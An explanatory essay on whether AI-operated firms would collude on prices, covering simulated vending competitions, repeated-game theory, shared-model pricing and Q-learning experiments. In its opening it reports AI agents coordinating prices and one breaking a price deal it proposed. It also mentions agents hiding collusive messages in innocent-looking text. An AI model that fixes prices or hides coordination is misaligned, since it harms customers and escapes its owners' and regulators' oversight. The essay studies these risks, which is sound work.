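# Would AI-operated firms collude by default? Evidence from simulated markets and the incentives behind it

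## What it would mean for AI-run firms to collude by default

In a test the company Andon Labs published in the summer of 2026, three AI agents ran competing vending machines for a simulated year and could email one another. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that the agents began to coordinate prices once they learned that their machines would compete on a busy San Francisco street, and that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol proposed a minimum price and soon sold below it.

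Among human shopkeepers, this would be an attempt at price fixing, the best-known form of collusion. *Algorithmic collusion* (2021), a research review, defines collusion as a coordinated strategy by which firms raise their joint profits, usually at their customers' expense. Economists worried about collusion through pricing software well before current AI. An AI agent can now take over a firm's commercial decisions after reading a few lines of plain instruction, and it can write to competitors if it has an email account. The question is whether firms run this way would collude in real markets when their owners ask only for a profit, and what would change the answer.

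### The firm, its agent and its instruction

An AI-operated firm is a business whose prices and other commercial decisions are made by an AI agent without a person approving each one. Small ones exist outside simulation. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven physical vending machines in the offices of AI companies and related businesses. Their agents decide what to stock, what to charge and which suppliers to use, while people help with physical jobs such as restocking. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has had an agent called Claudius run similar shops in San Francisco, New York and London. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer, 2024) lists two larger companies, Delta and Virgin Atlantic, as recent adopters of AI pricing tools. Using such a tool does not by itself make an airline AI-operated, because an analyst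 may still have to approve each fare.

In most experiments, the firm's only decision is its price. In the design of Fish and colleagues, which several later studies adopted, that decision is made by a language model, an AI system trained on text that reads a written instruction (the prompt) and replies in words. Each period, the prompt gives the model its goal, the cost of making one unit, some text to discourage absurdly high prices, and a table of the last 100 periods with every firm's price and its own firm's sales and profit. Because the model keeps no memory between calls, the prompt also includes the notes it wrote to itself in the previous period. The model explains its reasoning, rewrites its notes and names a price. All the firms' prices take effect at the same time, and simulated customers then buy. One run lasts 300 periods.

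The agents in this design do not know the formula that turns prices into sales, or that the competitor is also a machine. They cannot send messages, so prices are the only information that passes between them. An agent that runs a whole simulated business has to manage much more than prices. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* page also lists inventory, orders, supplier negotiation and daily fees.

"By default" means under an ordinary instruction to make a profit, with no instruction to collude and no added safeguard against it. Fish and colleagues tell their agents to "set prices which maximize the user's profit in the long run", and do not mention retaliation or price wars. In *Project Vend*, Willison (2025) quotes a similar brief for Claudius, which was to "generate profits" by stocking popular products from wholesalers.

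Ordinary instructions vary, however, and a result under one wording may fail under another. Fish and colleagues tried two endings to theirs. In one, they warned the agent against actions that undermine profitability, and in the other, they reminded it that pricing below the competitor will typically sell more. A shop owner could write either without thinking about competition law, so "by default" covers a family of instructions. Even the phrase "in the long run" matters, because a firm has reason to fear what its rival will do next week only if it cares about more than this week's revenue. Most owners would want a manager to be that patient.

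### Three ways for two shops to charge too much

Suppose two shops on one street sell the same umbrella. Competition would bring the price to $10, but together they would earn the most at $14.

If the owners email each other and settle on $14, they are engaged in explicit collusion: competitors agree, by communicating, to fix prices or divide a market. (They could also divide it, one shop taking umbrellas and the other raincoats.)

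Now suppose that the owners have never communicated. Last spring one of them cut the price to $12, and the other charged $10 for a month in response before gradually raising the price again. Today both charge $14, because each expects a price cut to lose more money than it brings in. This is tacit collusion, in which competitors keep prices high without communicating because each expects a price cut to be punished. The cut to $12 was a deviation, a price cut by one firm while its rivals keep their prices high. The month at $10 was a punishment if it was severe enough to make the deviation unprofitable.

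Both shops might also charge $14 because each owner adds $7 to the wholesale price and ignores what the other charges. If one cut its price to $12, the other would not respond, and the first would sell more umbrellas and make more money. The $14 price is supracompetitive, which means only that it is above the competitive price for whatever reason, but the shops are not colluding.

Neither a customer nor an economist can tell these streets apart from prices alone. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues stress this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), following the economist Joseph Harrington's view that collusion requires a scheme that rewards firms for keeping the price up and punishes them for cutting it. They cite an early simulation by the computer scientists Waltman and Kaymak that used Q-learning, a trial-and-error method that keeps a running estimate of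 the long-run profit from each action in each situation. The algorithms kept prices high by holding back output, but they held back even more when they had no memory and no concern for the future. A threat of punishment cannot work under those conditions, so the high prices look like a failure to learn. *Collusive Outcomes Without Collusion* (2024) finds something similar in a theoretical model, where two firms that care only about current profit choose their pricing algorithms independently and prices still climb to collusive levels.

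Some researchers use the word more broadly. Fish and colleagues call it algorithmic collusion whenever learning algorithms produce supracompetitive outcomes that no person designed them to produce. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) also adopts the broad sense but warns against confusing it with the strict one. The broad sense has some merit, since the customer pays $14 either way, but the strict sense is more useful for prediction. Shops that add $7 out of habit could earn more by charging less, so an owner who notices this, or a better model, may start cutting prices. Shops that expect rivals to punish a price cut don't have that incentive. Tran and Yu (2026), in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?*, add that breaking up a cartel requires different remedies from correcting agents that misread their market. "Collusion" without qualification is therefore best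 kept for the explicit and tacit kinds.

The distinction between those two also matters because competition law typically targets agreements. Older pricing algorithms could hardly make agreements, because they could communicate only through prices. Language models can negotiate in ordinary sentences. In *Emergent Collusion in LLM-Powered Multi-Agent Markets*, Ghaemi lists three main forms of collusion open to them: cartels agreed in plain language, tacit coordination, and messages hidden in innocent-looking text.

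### Can, do and would

Arguments about AI cartels tend to run three claims together.

The weakest claim is that AI agents can collude. One convincing demonstration is enough to establish it, even if the experimenter sets up conditions that favour collusion or tells the agents to cooperate.

The claim that agents do collude under an ordinary profit instruction is stronger. Testing it requires measuring how often they collude across many runs, several models and more than one wording of the instruction. The claim may well hold for some models but not others.

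Customers and regulators care about whether AI-operated firms would collude in real markets, which depends on more than the agents' dispositions. Competitors may use different models, costs and demand shift for reasons no agent can see, new firms can enter, and an owner may intervene on a lawyer's advice. These conditions could make collusion less likely than in experiments, but other differences could make it more likely. For example, an experiment that allows no messages cannot show what agents would do with an email account, so competitive behaviour in the laboratory would not establish that real firms would compete. Evidence about what agents do by default should change estimates of how likely collusion is in real markets, but deciding by how much requires a separate argument.

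### The market that most experiments share

Calvano and colleagues built a small simulated market for Q-learning algorithms in 2020, and much of the later work reuses it, which makes results easier to compare. Each firm sells one product and competes by setting its price at the same time as the others, which economists call Bertrand competition. Customers choose among the products according to a rule called logit demand.

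In words, every product exerts a pull on customers, which grows with its quality and shrinks with its price. A firm's sales are its own pull divided by the sum of all the pulls, including that of buying nothing. In symbols, firm i sells

qᵢ = exp((a − pᵢ)/μ) ÷ [ Σⱼ exp((a − pⱼ)/μ) + exp(a₀/μ) ]

and earns a profit of (pᵢ − c) × qᵢ. Here pᵢ is its price, a is quality, c is the cost of one unit, and the sum runs over all the firms. The parameter μ stands for differentiation, or how different the products seem to customers. When it is close to zero, a tiny price advantage wins nearly everyone, and when it is large, customers mostly stick to the product they like. The standard values are a = 2, c = 1 and μ = 0.25. The pull of buying nothing is exp(0) = 1, since a₀ = 0.

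Two prices serve as benchmarks. The competitive price is the one at which no firm can gain by changing only its own price in a single round (the one-round Nash equilibrium). The monopoly price is the one that maximises the firms' joint profit. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (Garra, 2026) gives a competitive price of 1.473 and a monopoly price of 1.925 for two firms. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) gives 1.331 and 2.054 for a market enlarged to four firms so that four different models could compete. The remaining figures are calculated from the formula.

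| | Two firms | Four firms |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive price | 1.47 | 1.33 |
| Monopoly price | 1.93 | 2.05 |
| Profit per firm at the competitive price | 0.223 | 0.082 |
| Profit per firm at the monopoly price | 0.337 | 0.201 |
| Customers who buy nothing, competitive price | 6% | 2% |
| Customers who buy nothing, monopoly price | 27% | 24% |

With more rivals, the competitive price is lower and each firm has more to gain from collusion. Moving from the competitive to the monopoly price multiplies each firm's profit by about 1.5 with two firms and by about 2.5 with four. Part of the harm falls on people who would have bought at the competitive price but go without at the monopoly price. The bottom rows show this harm, which prices alone do not.

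To compare outcomes, Calvano and colleagues use a scale on which 0 is profit at the competitive price and 1 is profit at the monopoly price:

profit index = (average profit per firm − competitive profit) ÷ (monopoly profit − competitive profit)

Suppose that two firms both charge 1.70. Each then sells 0.435 units at a margin of 0.70 and earns 0.304, so the index is (0.304 − 0.223) ÷ (0.337 − 0.223), or about 0.71, even though 1.70 is only halfway between the competitive and monopoly prices. As both firms raise their price from the competitive level, profit rises steeply at first and flattens out near the monopoly price, so they can collect most of the gains from collusion well before they reach it.

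Lee points out another problem with the index. If prices go far above the monopoly level, customers leave and profits collapse, so a low score may mean either fierce competition or extreme overpricing, and one has to look at the prices to know which. For example, two firms that both charged 3.00 would score about −1.6, below the score for perfect competition, although their few remaining customers would be paying twice the competitive price.

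Some studies instead use a Cournot market, in which each firm chooses how much to produce and the total quantity determines the price. Firms collude in these markets by holding back output, and producing more than one's share is the equivalent of cutting prices.

### What different kinds of evidence could show

Theory can show when a high price would be profitable if rivals punish price cuts, but not whether a particular agent would reach such an arrangement. Pricing experiments give more direct evidence of what agents do by default, because the experimenter controls the instruction and can see where prices settle. However, prices alone cannot distinguish tacit collusion from two shops that add $7 out of habit. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to provoke a reaction. Tran and Yu do this by copying a running market, forcing one agent to cut its price in the copy, and comparing how its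 rival behaves in the two versions.

In simulations of whole businesses, agents can write to one another, so researchers can find explicit collusion in the agents' own words. But so much else is happening that it is harder to tell what moved a price. Records from real markets involve actual customers and could show whether prices rise after firms hand pricing to software. However, firms seldom disclose what software they use, and Calvano and colleagues note that collusion is notoriously hard to detect from market outcomes. Trials of safeguards change one thing at a time, such as a warning in the prompt or a simulated fine, and are the most direct way to learn what would make agents compete.

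## When keeping prices high pays: the theory of repeated competition

A price cut wins an umbrella shop customers today, but whether it pays over a year depends on how its rival responds and how much the owner cares about later sales. Economists write this trade-off as a single inequality, which helps show what changes when an AI agent sets the prices.

### One good week against many worse ones

Let C be each firm's profit per period while every firm charges the collusive price, and N its profit when they all charge the competitive price. D is the profit of a firm that deviates while its rivals still charge the collusive price. Suppose the rivals respond by charging the competitive price for good. The discount factor δ is a number from 0 to 1 that expresses how much a firm values next period's profit relative to this period's. A firm that keeps its price high earns, in today's value,

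C + δC + δ²C + … = C ÷ (1 − δ)

A firm that deviates collects D once and N in every later period:

D + δN + δ²N + … = D + δN ÷ (1 − δ)

Keeping the price high pays if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by (1 − δ) and rearranging gives

δ ≥ (D − C) ÷ (D − N)

The numerator is the one-off gain from deviating, and the denominator is that gain plus the profit the firm gives up in each later period.

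The threat has to be believable as well as painful. It is believable here because no firm can gain by charging anything else once the others charge the competitive price. Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, credit this form of punishment to the economist James Friedman.

In the four-firm market that Lee uses, C is 0.201 and N is 0.082. To find D, hold three firms at the monopoly price of 2.05 and let the fourth choose its most profitable price. That price is about 1.61. The firm then serves 59% of potential customers instead of 19%, and earns about 0.355. The condition becomes

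δ ≥ (0.355 − 0.201) ÷ (0.355 − 0.082) ≈ 0.56

Few businesses are too impatient to keep prices high in this way. *The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), a report for the European Commission, points out that a firm that can borrow freely at interest rate R per period has a discount factor of 1 ÷ (1 + R). A threshold of 0.56 corresponds to an interest rate of about 78% per period. At 10% a year, a shop that changes its prices once a year has a discount factor of 0.91, and one that changes them daily has a discount factor of 0.9997.

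Sellers need even less patience to collude on a lower price. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) derives the same condition for two sellers with a simpler demand rule, and proves that the threshold rises with the price the sellers try to hold. The same is true in the four-firm market, where holding a price of 1.70 instead of 2.05 requires a discount factor of only 0.33 and still earns 68% of the extra profit that the monopoly price would.

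The price war does not have to last forever either. A firm that deviates gains 0.154 once, then earns 0.12 less than under collusion in each period at the competitive price. Two periods of punishment are enough to deter any firm with a discount factor of at least 0.74. So if rivals in an experiment retaliate only briefly before raising their prices again, that punishment may still be enough to deter deviation.

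Now add a penalty. Suppose that in each period a firm charging the cartel price faces a 1% chance of a fine of 5, about 25 periods' worth of collusive profit. The expected penalty is 0.05 per period. If a firm escapes it by deviating, the profit from staying in the cartel falls to 0.151 while D and N stay the same, and the threshold rises to 0.75. At 0.10 it is 0.93. At about 0.12 the penalty consumes the whole gain from collusion, and no amount of patience makes the cartel worthwhile. (If the penalty also applied in the period of the deviation, a penalty of 0.05 would raise the threshold only to 0.69, but the limit would still be 0.12.)

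By this arithmetic, modest fines would not be enough to deter collusion. For a firm with a discount factor of 0.91, the expected penalty has to reach about 0.095 per period, or four-fifths of the gain from collusion, before deviating is more profitable than colluding. For a firm that reprices daily, the expected penalty has to equal nearly all of that gain.

### What an AI agent would change

The table shows the same calculation for the four-firm market under other assumptions, using variants of the condition that Ivaldi and colleagues and Keppo and colleagues derive. Except where a row changes one of these assumptions, the firms charge the monopoly price, and rivals notice every price cut and respond in the next period.

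| Assumption | Discount factor needed |
|---|---|
| Four firms, no other change | 0.56 |
| Two firms instead of four | 0.39 |
| Rivals notice only half of all price cuts | 0.72 |
| A 50% chance in each later period that a new firm enters and drives profits to the competitive level for that period | 0.72 |
| Rivals take two periods to respond | 0.75 |
| Rivals take four periods to respond | 0.87 |
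| Expected penalty of 0.05 per period | 0.75 |

Ivaldi and colleagues explain that collusion is harder with more firms. Each firm gets a smaller share of the collusive profit, so it has less to lose by cutting its price, and a price cut can take customers from more rivals. If the products are identical, the threshold for n firms is 1 − 1/n, or 0.50 for two firms and 0.75 for four. The thresholds in the simulated market are lower because some customers stay with the product they like even when another is cheaper. Having an AI agent set prices does not by itself change the number of sellers.

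Using AI agents to set prices probably changes how quickly firms notice a rival's price cut. An agent can check every rival's website each morning, while a shop owner might check once a month. Faster detection matters because the threat of punishment does little to deter a firm that expects to escape detection. If firms can see only their own sales, a bad week may mean that a rival has secretly cut its price or just that demand was low, a problem that the economists Edward Green and Robert Porter analysed. Firms then have to start price wars after some bad weeks when no one cheated, because otherwise cheats could always blame low demand. An agent that reads public prices still can't see private discounts.

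Frequent price changes also make collusion easier to sustain. Ivaldi and colleagues illustrate the opposite case with the US government's practice of buying vaccines in bulk. Large, infrequent contracts give each bidder more to gain from undercutting now and delay any retaliation. When software reprices every hour, a price cut may win only an hour of extra sales before rivals match it.

If AI agents make it cheap to start and run a business, more new competitors may enter and break up cartels. High prices attract new firms, and the prospect of their entry lowers the value of future collusive profits. In the formula, a 50% chance of entry has the same effect as a 50% chance that rivals miss a price cut. Cheaper entry would help less where new firms need a licence, a patent or a good location.

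Patience is unusual because the owner can set it with a one-sentence instruction to the agent. Keppo and colleagues treat the discount factor as something firms choose when they tell an agent how far ahead to look, and their experiments test whether agents follow that instruction. A firm with cheap credit can still have an impatient agent if the instruction mentions only this week's profit.

The formula has no term for communication, because an email changes neither the gain from a price cut nor the loss from a price war. Communication does help firms settle on a price and agree on what counts as cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues, for example, ask whether a Christmas promotion would violate the spirit of a tacit understanding. Two shops can resolve that question in one exchange of messages, but without communication they might resolve it through a price war. Language models make such exchanges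 almost effortless, though the messages leave a written record, which could raise the expected penalty. Communication also makes it easier to forgive cheating, and a firm that expects to negotiate its way back into the cartel by the next morning has much less reason to fear a long price war.

### The pull of a price cut

Firms are still tempted to cheat. In the four-firm market, the best deviation raises a firm's profit for that period by 77%. Cheating is most profitable when the other three firms keep their prices high, and it cuts each of their profits by about half.

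A small cut is tempting too. A firm that charges 2.00 while the others charge 2.05 earns 13% more, and each rival loses about 4%. Rivals can easily mistake that loss for a slow week if the firm hides the cut in a coupon or a free accessory. In Andon Labs' vending test, the agent that sold below the minimum price it had itself proposed was making the choice that earns more when only one period counts.

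Collusion is harder to sustain when demand is unusually high, because a price cut then wins more sales than usual, while the punishment falls in ordinary periods. For two firms with identical products and demand that is randomly 50% above or below average, the threshold for collusion rises from 0.50 to 0.60 under Ivaldi and colleagues' formula. Their analysis suggests that collusion is most fragile at the start of a recession, when demand is still high but firms can see it falling.

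A single impatient firm can also make an equal division of the market unsustainable. Suppose that three firms sell identical products, two with a discount factor of 0.8 and the third with 0.5. If each has a third of the market, the impatient firm would rather cheat. The patient firms can keep it in the cartel by taking a fifth of the market each and leaving it three-fifths, which works as long as the impatient firm's discount factor is at least 0.4. Firms seem unlikely to agree on such an unequal split without communicating.

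A known final day also undermines collusion. On that day firms have no future profits to protect, so every firm cuts its price. The day before, each firm knows that prices will fall the next day whatever it does, so it has no reason to keep its price high then either. The same reasoning applies to every earlier day, back to the first. Agents that know when their simulated business closes are in this position. Lee's prompt avoids the problem by telling the agents that the game lasts an unknown number of rounds.

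The argument about the final day is weaker in practice. Fudenberg and Maskin note that experiments and anecdotes suggest people often cooperate in long games with a fixed end. They also prove that a small chance of facing an "irrational" opponent, one who punishes even against its own interest, can restore the outcomes that are possible without a final day. A language model might be such an opponent if no rival can fully predict its reactions.

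The incentive to cheat is therefore a serious obstacle to collusion, but the threshold of 0.56 already accounts for it. When firms notice price cuts and respond soon, ordinary commercial patience is enough to overcome that incentive. Cheating seems most likely when price cuts are secret, when the market is about to shrink or close, or when an agent does not look ahead.

### Why the theory does not predict a cartel

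A firm that can profitably collude may still compete. Game theorists have a general result about this, which they call the folk theorem because it circulated among them before anyone published it. Fudenberg and Maskin proved a version for players who discount the future. If the players are patient enough, repeated play can sustain any feasible combination of average payoffs that gives each player more than the worst the others could force on it. (With three or more players, the proof needs an extra technical condition.)

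That is a very large set of outcomes. If three firms in the four-firm market sold at cost, the fourth could still earn about 0.027 per period. Firms that are patient enough could therefore sustain the monopoly profit of 0.201 each, or 0.15, or even 0.05, which is less than they would earn from ordinary competition. They could also charge the competitive price in every period, since no firm would gain by charging a different price.

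The condition for identical products rules out very little. At 10% annual interest and with daily price changes, more than 3,000 shops could in principle sustain the monopoly price together. But the theory assumes that the shops have already settled on the same price and the same way to punish any shop that undercuts it, and nobody expects 3,000 shops to do that without communicating.

Ivaldi and colleagues draw the same lesson for merger control. Theory can show whether a change in the market makes collusion easier to sustain, but it cannot alone establish whether firms are colluding, because firms that could collude may well treat each period as if it were the last.

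The theory doesn't settle how AI-operated firms would behave by default. Under it, two agents with the same costs, the same patience and the same view of each other's prices could settle at 1.33 or at 2.05. The outcome may depend on the text a model learned from, a phrase in its instructions or the first price a rival happens to charge. Only evidence about how agents behave can show which outcome is common.

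### When both sellers ask the same model

*LLM Collusion* (Cao and Hu, 2026) offers a theory of that selection. In this theory, high prices come from the sellers' shared adviser and how its developer retrains it, without either seller having to threaten the other.

Two sellers each choose a high or a low price. If both choose high, each earns 2r, where r is a number between 1 and 2. If both choose low, each earns 2. If they differ, the low-price seller earns 2 + r and the high-price seller earns r. With r = 1.5, each earns 3 if both choose high and 2 if both choose low; if they differ, the low-price seller earns 3.5 and the high-price seller earns 1.5. Each seller therefore earns more by choosing the low price, whatever the other does.

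Both sellers ask the same language model for a price and follow its advice. In each round the model is in the same hidden mode for both sellers, either high-price or low-price. The model's propensity, θ, is the probability that it is in the high-price mode. Each seller's recommendation matches the mode with probability ρ, the output fidelity, and mismatches are independent between sellers. A business that wants consistent answers will reduce the randomness in the model's output, which raises ρ.

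The model's developer then collects the sellers' prices and profits and retrains the model on them. θ rises if high-price recommendations earned more on average than low-price ones, and falls otherwise.

Suppose r = 1.5 and both modes start equally likely. If ρ is 0.85, a seller who receives a high recommendation has a 74.5% chance that the other received one too. High recommendations therefore earn 2.62 on average and low ones 2.38, so retraining pushes the model towards high prices. If ρ is 0.70, the sellers' recommendations differ more often. High recommendations then earn 2.37 and low ones 2.63, so retraining pushes the model towards low prices.

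Cao and Hu prove that the switch happens at a critical fidelity of

ρ* = ½ × [1 + √((2 − r) ÷ r)]

or about 0.79 when r = 1.5. Below it, the model always ends up in the low-price mode. Above it, there are two stable outcomes, and the starting propensity decides between them. With ρ at 0.85, a model that starts with θ below 0.154 drifts to low prices, and one that starts above it settles at 0.846. Even a model that initially favours high prices only one time in five would therefore drift upwards. In the long run, each seller receives a high recommendation about 74% of the time and earns 2.74 on average, compared with 2 under competition and 3 if both always charged the high price. With perfect fidelity, the model moves all the way to high prices from any starting point strictly between 0 and 1.

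When a model is retrained on less data at a time, chance is more likely to move it from one outcome to the other. In simulations with ρ at 0.85 and an even starting propensity, 15% of 20 runs ended at the high-price outcome when the developer retrained after every round. The share was 70% with four rounds per retraining, 95% with 16 and 100% with 64. Developers usually release major updates every 6 to 12 months, so Cao and Hu expect the batches of data between real updates to be large.

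The mechanism depends on a mistaken inference. High recommendations do well because they tend to arrive when the rival has received one too, but retraining attributes the benefit to the high price itself. A seller who understood this could treat a high recommendation as a sign that the rival was also about to charge a high price, and undercut it without facing retaliation in the model. The prices are therefore supracompetitive but not tacit collusion in the strict sense, although the paper says they resemble it. The June 2026 revision has a more accurate title, *Supracompetitive Pricing Under AI Monoculture* (Cao and Hu, 2026).

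The high-price outcome therefore depends heavily on whether sellers follow the pricing advice. Cao and Hu argue that they will, because overriding a pricing system takes an analyst's time and disrupts automated work. That is plausible for an AI-operated firm, where by definition nobody approves each price. But even occasional departures from the advice can matter. With ρ at 0.85, if each seller ignored the advice one time in five and tossed a coin instead, the effective fidelity would fall to 0.78, just below the critical value, and the high-price outcome would disappear. Cao and Hu add in the revision that spreading sellers across several AI providers has the same effect.

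The feedback loop is the least realistic part of the theory. A developer would have to see what the sellers charged and earned, or infer it from whether they kept following the advice, and that signal would have to affect a general-purpose model despite everything else that shapes it. Cao and Hu cite data-sharing policies at Google, Anthropic and xAI as evidence that developers could collect such data, but these policies don't show that any developer trains a model on pricing profits. Their sellers also ask for advice without providing any price history, while the agents in most pricing experiments see a long table of past prices. The correlation is the more durable part of the theory, because two firms that ask the same model similar questions may get similar prices even if no one ever retrains it.

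### What the owner gains by delegating

Owners have ordinary reasons to hand pricing to an agent, which is cheap, works at night and responds to rivals faster than a person could. Higher prices can be an unplanned side effect, though an owner may come to value them.

*Homogeneous Algorithms Can Reduce Competition in Personalized Pricing* (Jo, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) models firms that use algorithms to predict what each customer would pay. When the algorithms make similar predictions, the firms' prices move together and customers are worse off. Firms may accept less accurate predictions in return for this coordination, so an owner could have a reason to buy the same tool as a competitor even when a more accurate one is available.

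An owner faces a similar calculation when wording the agent's instruction. Suppose the agent would collude if nobody mentioned collusion. In the four-firm market, an owner who forbids it gives up as much as 0.12 in profit per period. An owner who orders it creates a document that a court could read, which raises the expected penalty. Saying nothing about collusion keeps the profit and avoids the document. The owner need not intend any of this, because "maximise long-run profit" is also the obvious instruction to write.

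For the same reason, an owner can profit from not knowing what the agent does. An owner who reads the agent's messages and finds a price agreement must either end it and lose the profit or continue it knowingly. If penalties are heavier for owners who knew, an owner does better by not reading the messages. The high-price outcome in Cao and Hu's model would make this easier, because its occasional low prices provide what they call "plausible deniability". If owners are liable for whatever their agents do, ignorance has no advantage and checking the messages is a sensible precaution.

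But each owner would earn the most if the other firms kept their prices high and its own firm undercut them. A firm that undercuts three high-priced rivals earns 0.355, while each of them earns about 0.10. In Lee's mixed markets, the model that opened with the highest price earned the least of the three that colluded. An owner who compares agents by profit might therefore replace one that keeps the market's price up with one that follows a few cents below. If every owner did this, prices might not stay high.

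Which agent an owner prefers can depend on how long the owner waits before judging. Suppose an owner compares an agent that keeps to the monopoly price with one that undercuts it, and rivals retaliate from the next period onwards. After two periods the undercutting agent is ahead, with a total profit of 0.44 against 0.40. After three it is behind, with 0.52 against 0.60. An owner who checks the results after a few days of hourly price changes would therefore keep the agent that colludes, even without asking why it earned more.

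## Pricing algorithms that learn by trial and error

Klein (2020), in *Autonomous Algorithmic Collusion*, traces the debate to the legal scholars Mehra, Ezrachi and Stucke, who warned that algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement that a court could punish. Some economists doubted this because two algorithms would have to settle on the same high price and the same response to undercutting, and experiments with people suggested that such coordination usually takes illegal communication. To test whether algorithms could manage it without communicating, researchers put Q-learning algorithms into simulated markets.

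### How Q-learning arrives at a price

A Q-learning algorithm keeps a table. In the two-firm market of Calvano and colleagues, each row stands for a pair of prices the firms could have charged last period, and each column for one of 15 prices the algorithm could charge now, so the table has 225 rows and 3,375 cells. Each cell holds an estimate of the discounted long-run profit from charging that column's price after that row's pair of prices.

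Every period, the algorithm finds the row for the current situation and either charges the price with the highest estimate or explores by charging a random one. It then sees its profit and the rival's price, and updates the single cell it has just used:

new estimate = (1 − α) × old estimate + α × (profit + δ × best estimate in the new situation)

The learning rate α is the weight the algorithm gives to new information. Calvano and colleagues set α to 0.15 and the discount factor δ to 0.95 in the experiment they studied most closely.

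Suppose both firms charged 1.93 last period, and the algorithm's estimate for cutting to 1.66 is 6.00. It tries the cut while its rival stays at 1.93, and earns 0.41 instead of 0.34. If the rival has tended to respond to price cuts with its own, the algorithm's highest estimate for any price in the new situation may be only 5.60. The trial then implies a value of 0.41 + 0.95 × 5.60 = 5.73 for the cut, so the estimate falls to 5.96, even though the cut made money that period. If the rival has tended to ignore price cuts and the highest estimate is 6.40, the estimate for the cut rises to 6.07. An algorithm can therefore learn to avoid price cuts that lead to retaliation without any concept of a rival.

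The algorithm explores less as it gains experience. In the same experiment, the chance that it picks a price at random starts at 100%, falls to 67% after 100,000 periods and is about 2% after a million. By the end, it has visited each cell about 20 times through exploration alone.

### The price war after a forced cut

Calvano and colleagues ran 1,000 sessions for each combination of learning rate and exploration speed. They stopped a session once neither algorithm had changed its preferred price in any situation for 100,000 periods, which took from about 400,000 periods to several million. The profit index ended between 0.70 and 0.90 across the combinations and averaged 0.85 in the main experiment.

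They then forced one trained algorithm to cut its price for a single period. In sessions where both firms had settled at 1.78, the rival responded by cutting its own price by about 13%, to roughly 1.54, almost regardless of the size of the original cut. The first algorithm, again choosing its own price, also priced low that period. In most cases the price war ended after five to seven periods. The original cut reduced that firm's discounted profits by 3–4%, and it was unprofitable in more than 95% of cases.

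After a small price cut, both algorithms then charged less than the cut price. This makes sense as punishment but is hard to explain as a simple drift back to a resting point. The algorithms also priced close to the competitive level when punishment could not work. Without a memory of past prices, they made only modest extra profits. With a discount factor of 0.35, just below the level needed to sustain the monopoly price, the index fell to 0.16, and up to 0.12 of that could come from the coarse grid of available prices.

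The index was 0.64 with three firms and 0.56 with four. Early laboratory experiments with people almost never found tacit collusion among four or more sellers, though later results have been more mixed. Unpredictable entry weakened collusion more. When one firm entered and left the market at random, the index dropped below 0.60 and price cuts were profitable in a sizeable fraction of cases.

Klein tested whether the result depends on firms setting prices at the same time. In his market, two firms sell identical products and take turns setting prices, and each sees only the other's current price. With seven possible prices, 667 of 1,000 runs ended in collusion that neither firm could profitably leave, 241 of them at the monopoly price. When he forced one firm to cut its price in those 241 runs, prices kept falling and then jumped back up, and the firm that had cut lost money overall.

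With a finer grid of 25 possible prices, this kind of stable collusion almost disappeared. The firms undercut each other step by step until one of them, always the same one within a run, raised its price sharply and the cycle began again. Prices still stayed high enough to keep average profits above the competitive benchmark, but the firm that raised its price bore the cost of each reset while the other benefited.

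### Ninety-seven years of practice

Learning took an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the settings that Calvano and colleagues tried. A shop that changed its price every hour would need 97 years, and would choose most of its prices at random for the first few years. *Artificial Collusion* (Den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel, 2026) concludes that Q-learning can reach collusion only on timescales irrelevant to the firm's objective. At a discount factor of 0.95 per period, profit 100 periods from now counts for 0.6% of the same profit today.

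The usual answer to slow learning is to train the algorithm in a simulation first. *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm* (2025) does this by having the algorithm play against itself, arguing that learning in a live market is impractical. But algorithms that have learned to collude with one partner may not collude with another. When Calvano and colleagues paired trained algorithms with new partners, the profit index fell from 0.85 to about 0.20. It then recovered most of the loss in less than a tenth of the original training time, although a tenth of 850,000 hours is still almost ten years. *Algorithmic Pricing and Algorithmic Collusion* (2025), a review, also describes research in which collusion broke down when algorithms moved from their training environment to the market.

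Experiments with faster algorithms are a better answer to the objection that learning takes too long. In *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026), more advanced algorithms sometimes learned collusive prices much sooner, with each firm responding optimally to the other. *Beyond Human Intervention* (2025) likewise argues that slightly more complex algorithms overcome common objections to the realism of these experiments. The research review *Algorithmic collusion* covers an experiment with deep Q-learning, which replaces the table with a neural network. Those algorithms learned to collude faster than ordinary Q-learners but ended with lower profits. Slow learning is therefore a serious objection to the original experiment, but a weak reason to think that no learning algorithm could collude.

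Den Boer and colleagues also object to how closely the standard experiment synchronises the two firms, a problem that faster learning does not solve. Both firms use the same algorithm, start at the same moment, and share the same settings and list of prices. They keep using that algorithm even though the first alternative pricing rule outperforms it. Den Boer and colleagues argue that this much synchronisation suggests the firms would need an explicit cartel agreement to arrange it.

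Calvano and colleagues found little room to exploit their algorithms after training, since a perfect response to the rival would have raised profits by only about 0.2% on average. They left open whether a rival could exploit the algorithms during training. In the experiment that the research review describes, deep Q-learning beat ordinary Q-learning, and in a 2026 tournament most standard learners ended near competitive prices. Collusion between identical learners is therefore poor evidence of how firms would behave if they chose their software independently.

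### High prices by accident

Another objection is that the algorithms might have stopped learning too early. Suppose an umbrella shop tries $12 in the same week that its rival tries $11. It sells few umbrellas, so it lowers its estimate of what it can earn at $12. If it stops exploring before it tries $12 against a rival that charges $14, it will never learn that the cut would have raised its profit. Both shops may then stay at $14 even though neither would punish the other for cutting its price.

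Abada and Lambin (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?*, studied algorithms that operate batteries in an electricity market and showed that apparent collusion could result from this kind of imperfect exploration. *Learning to Charge More* (2025) provides some of the theory. It derives conditions under which high prices persist among Q-learners with limited experimentation, and a lower bound on the probability that those prices emerge.

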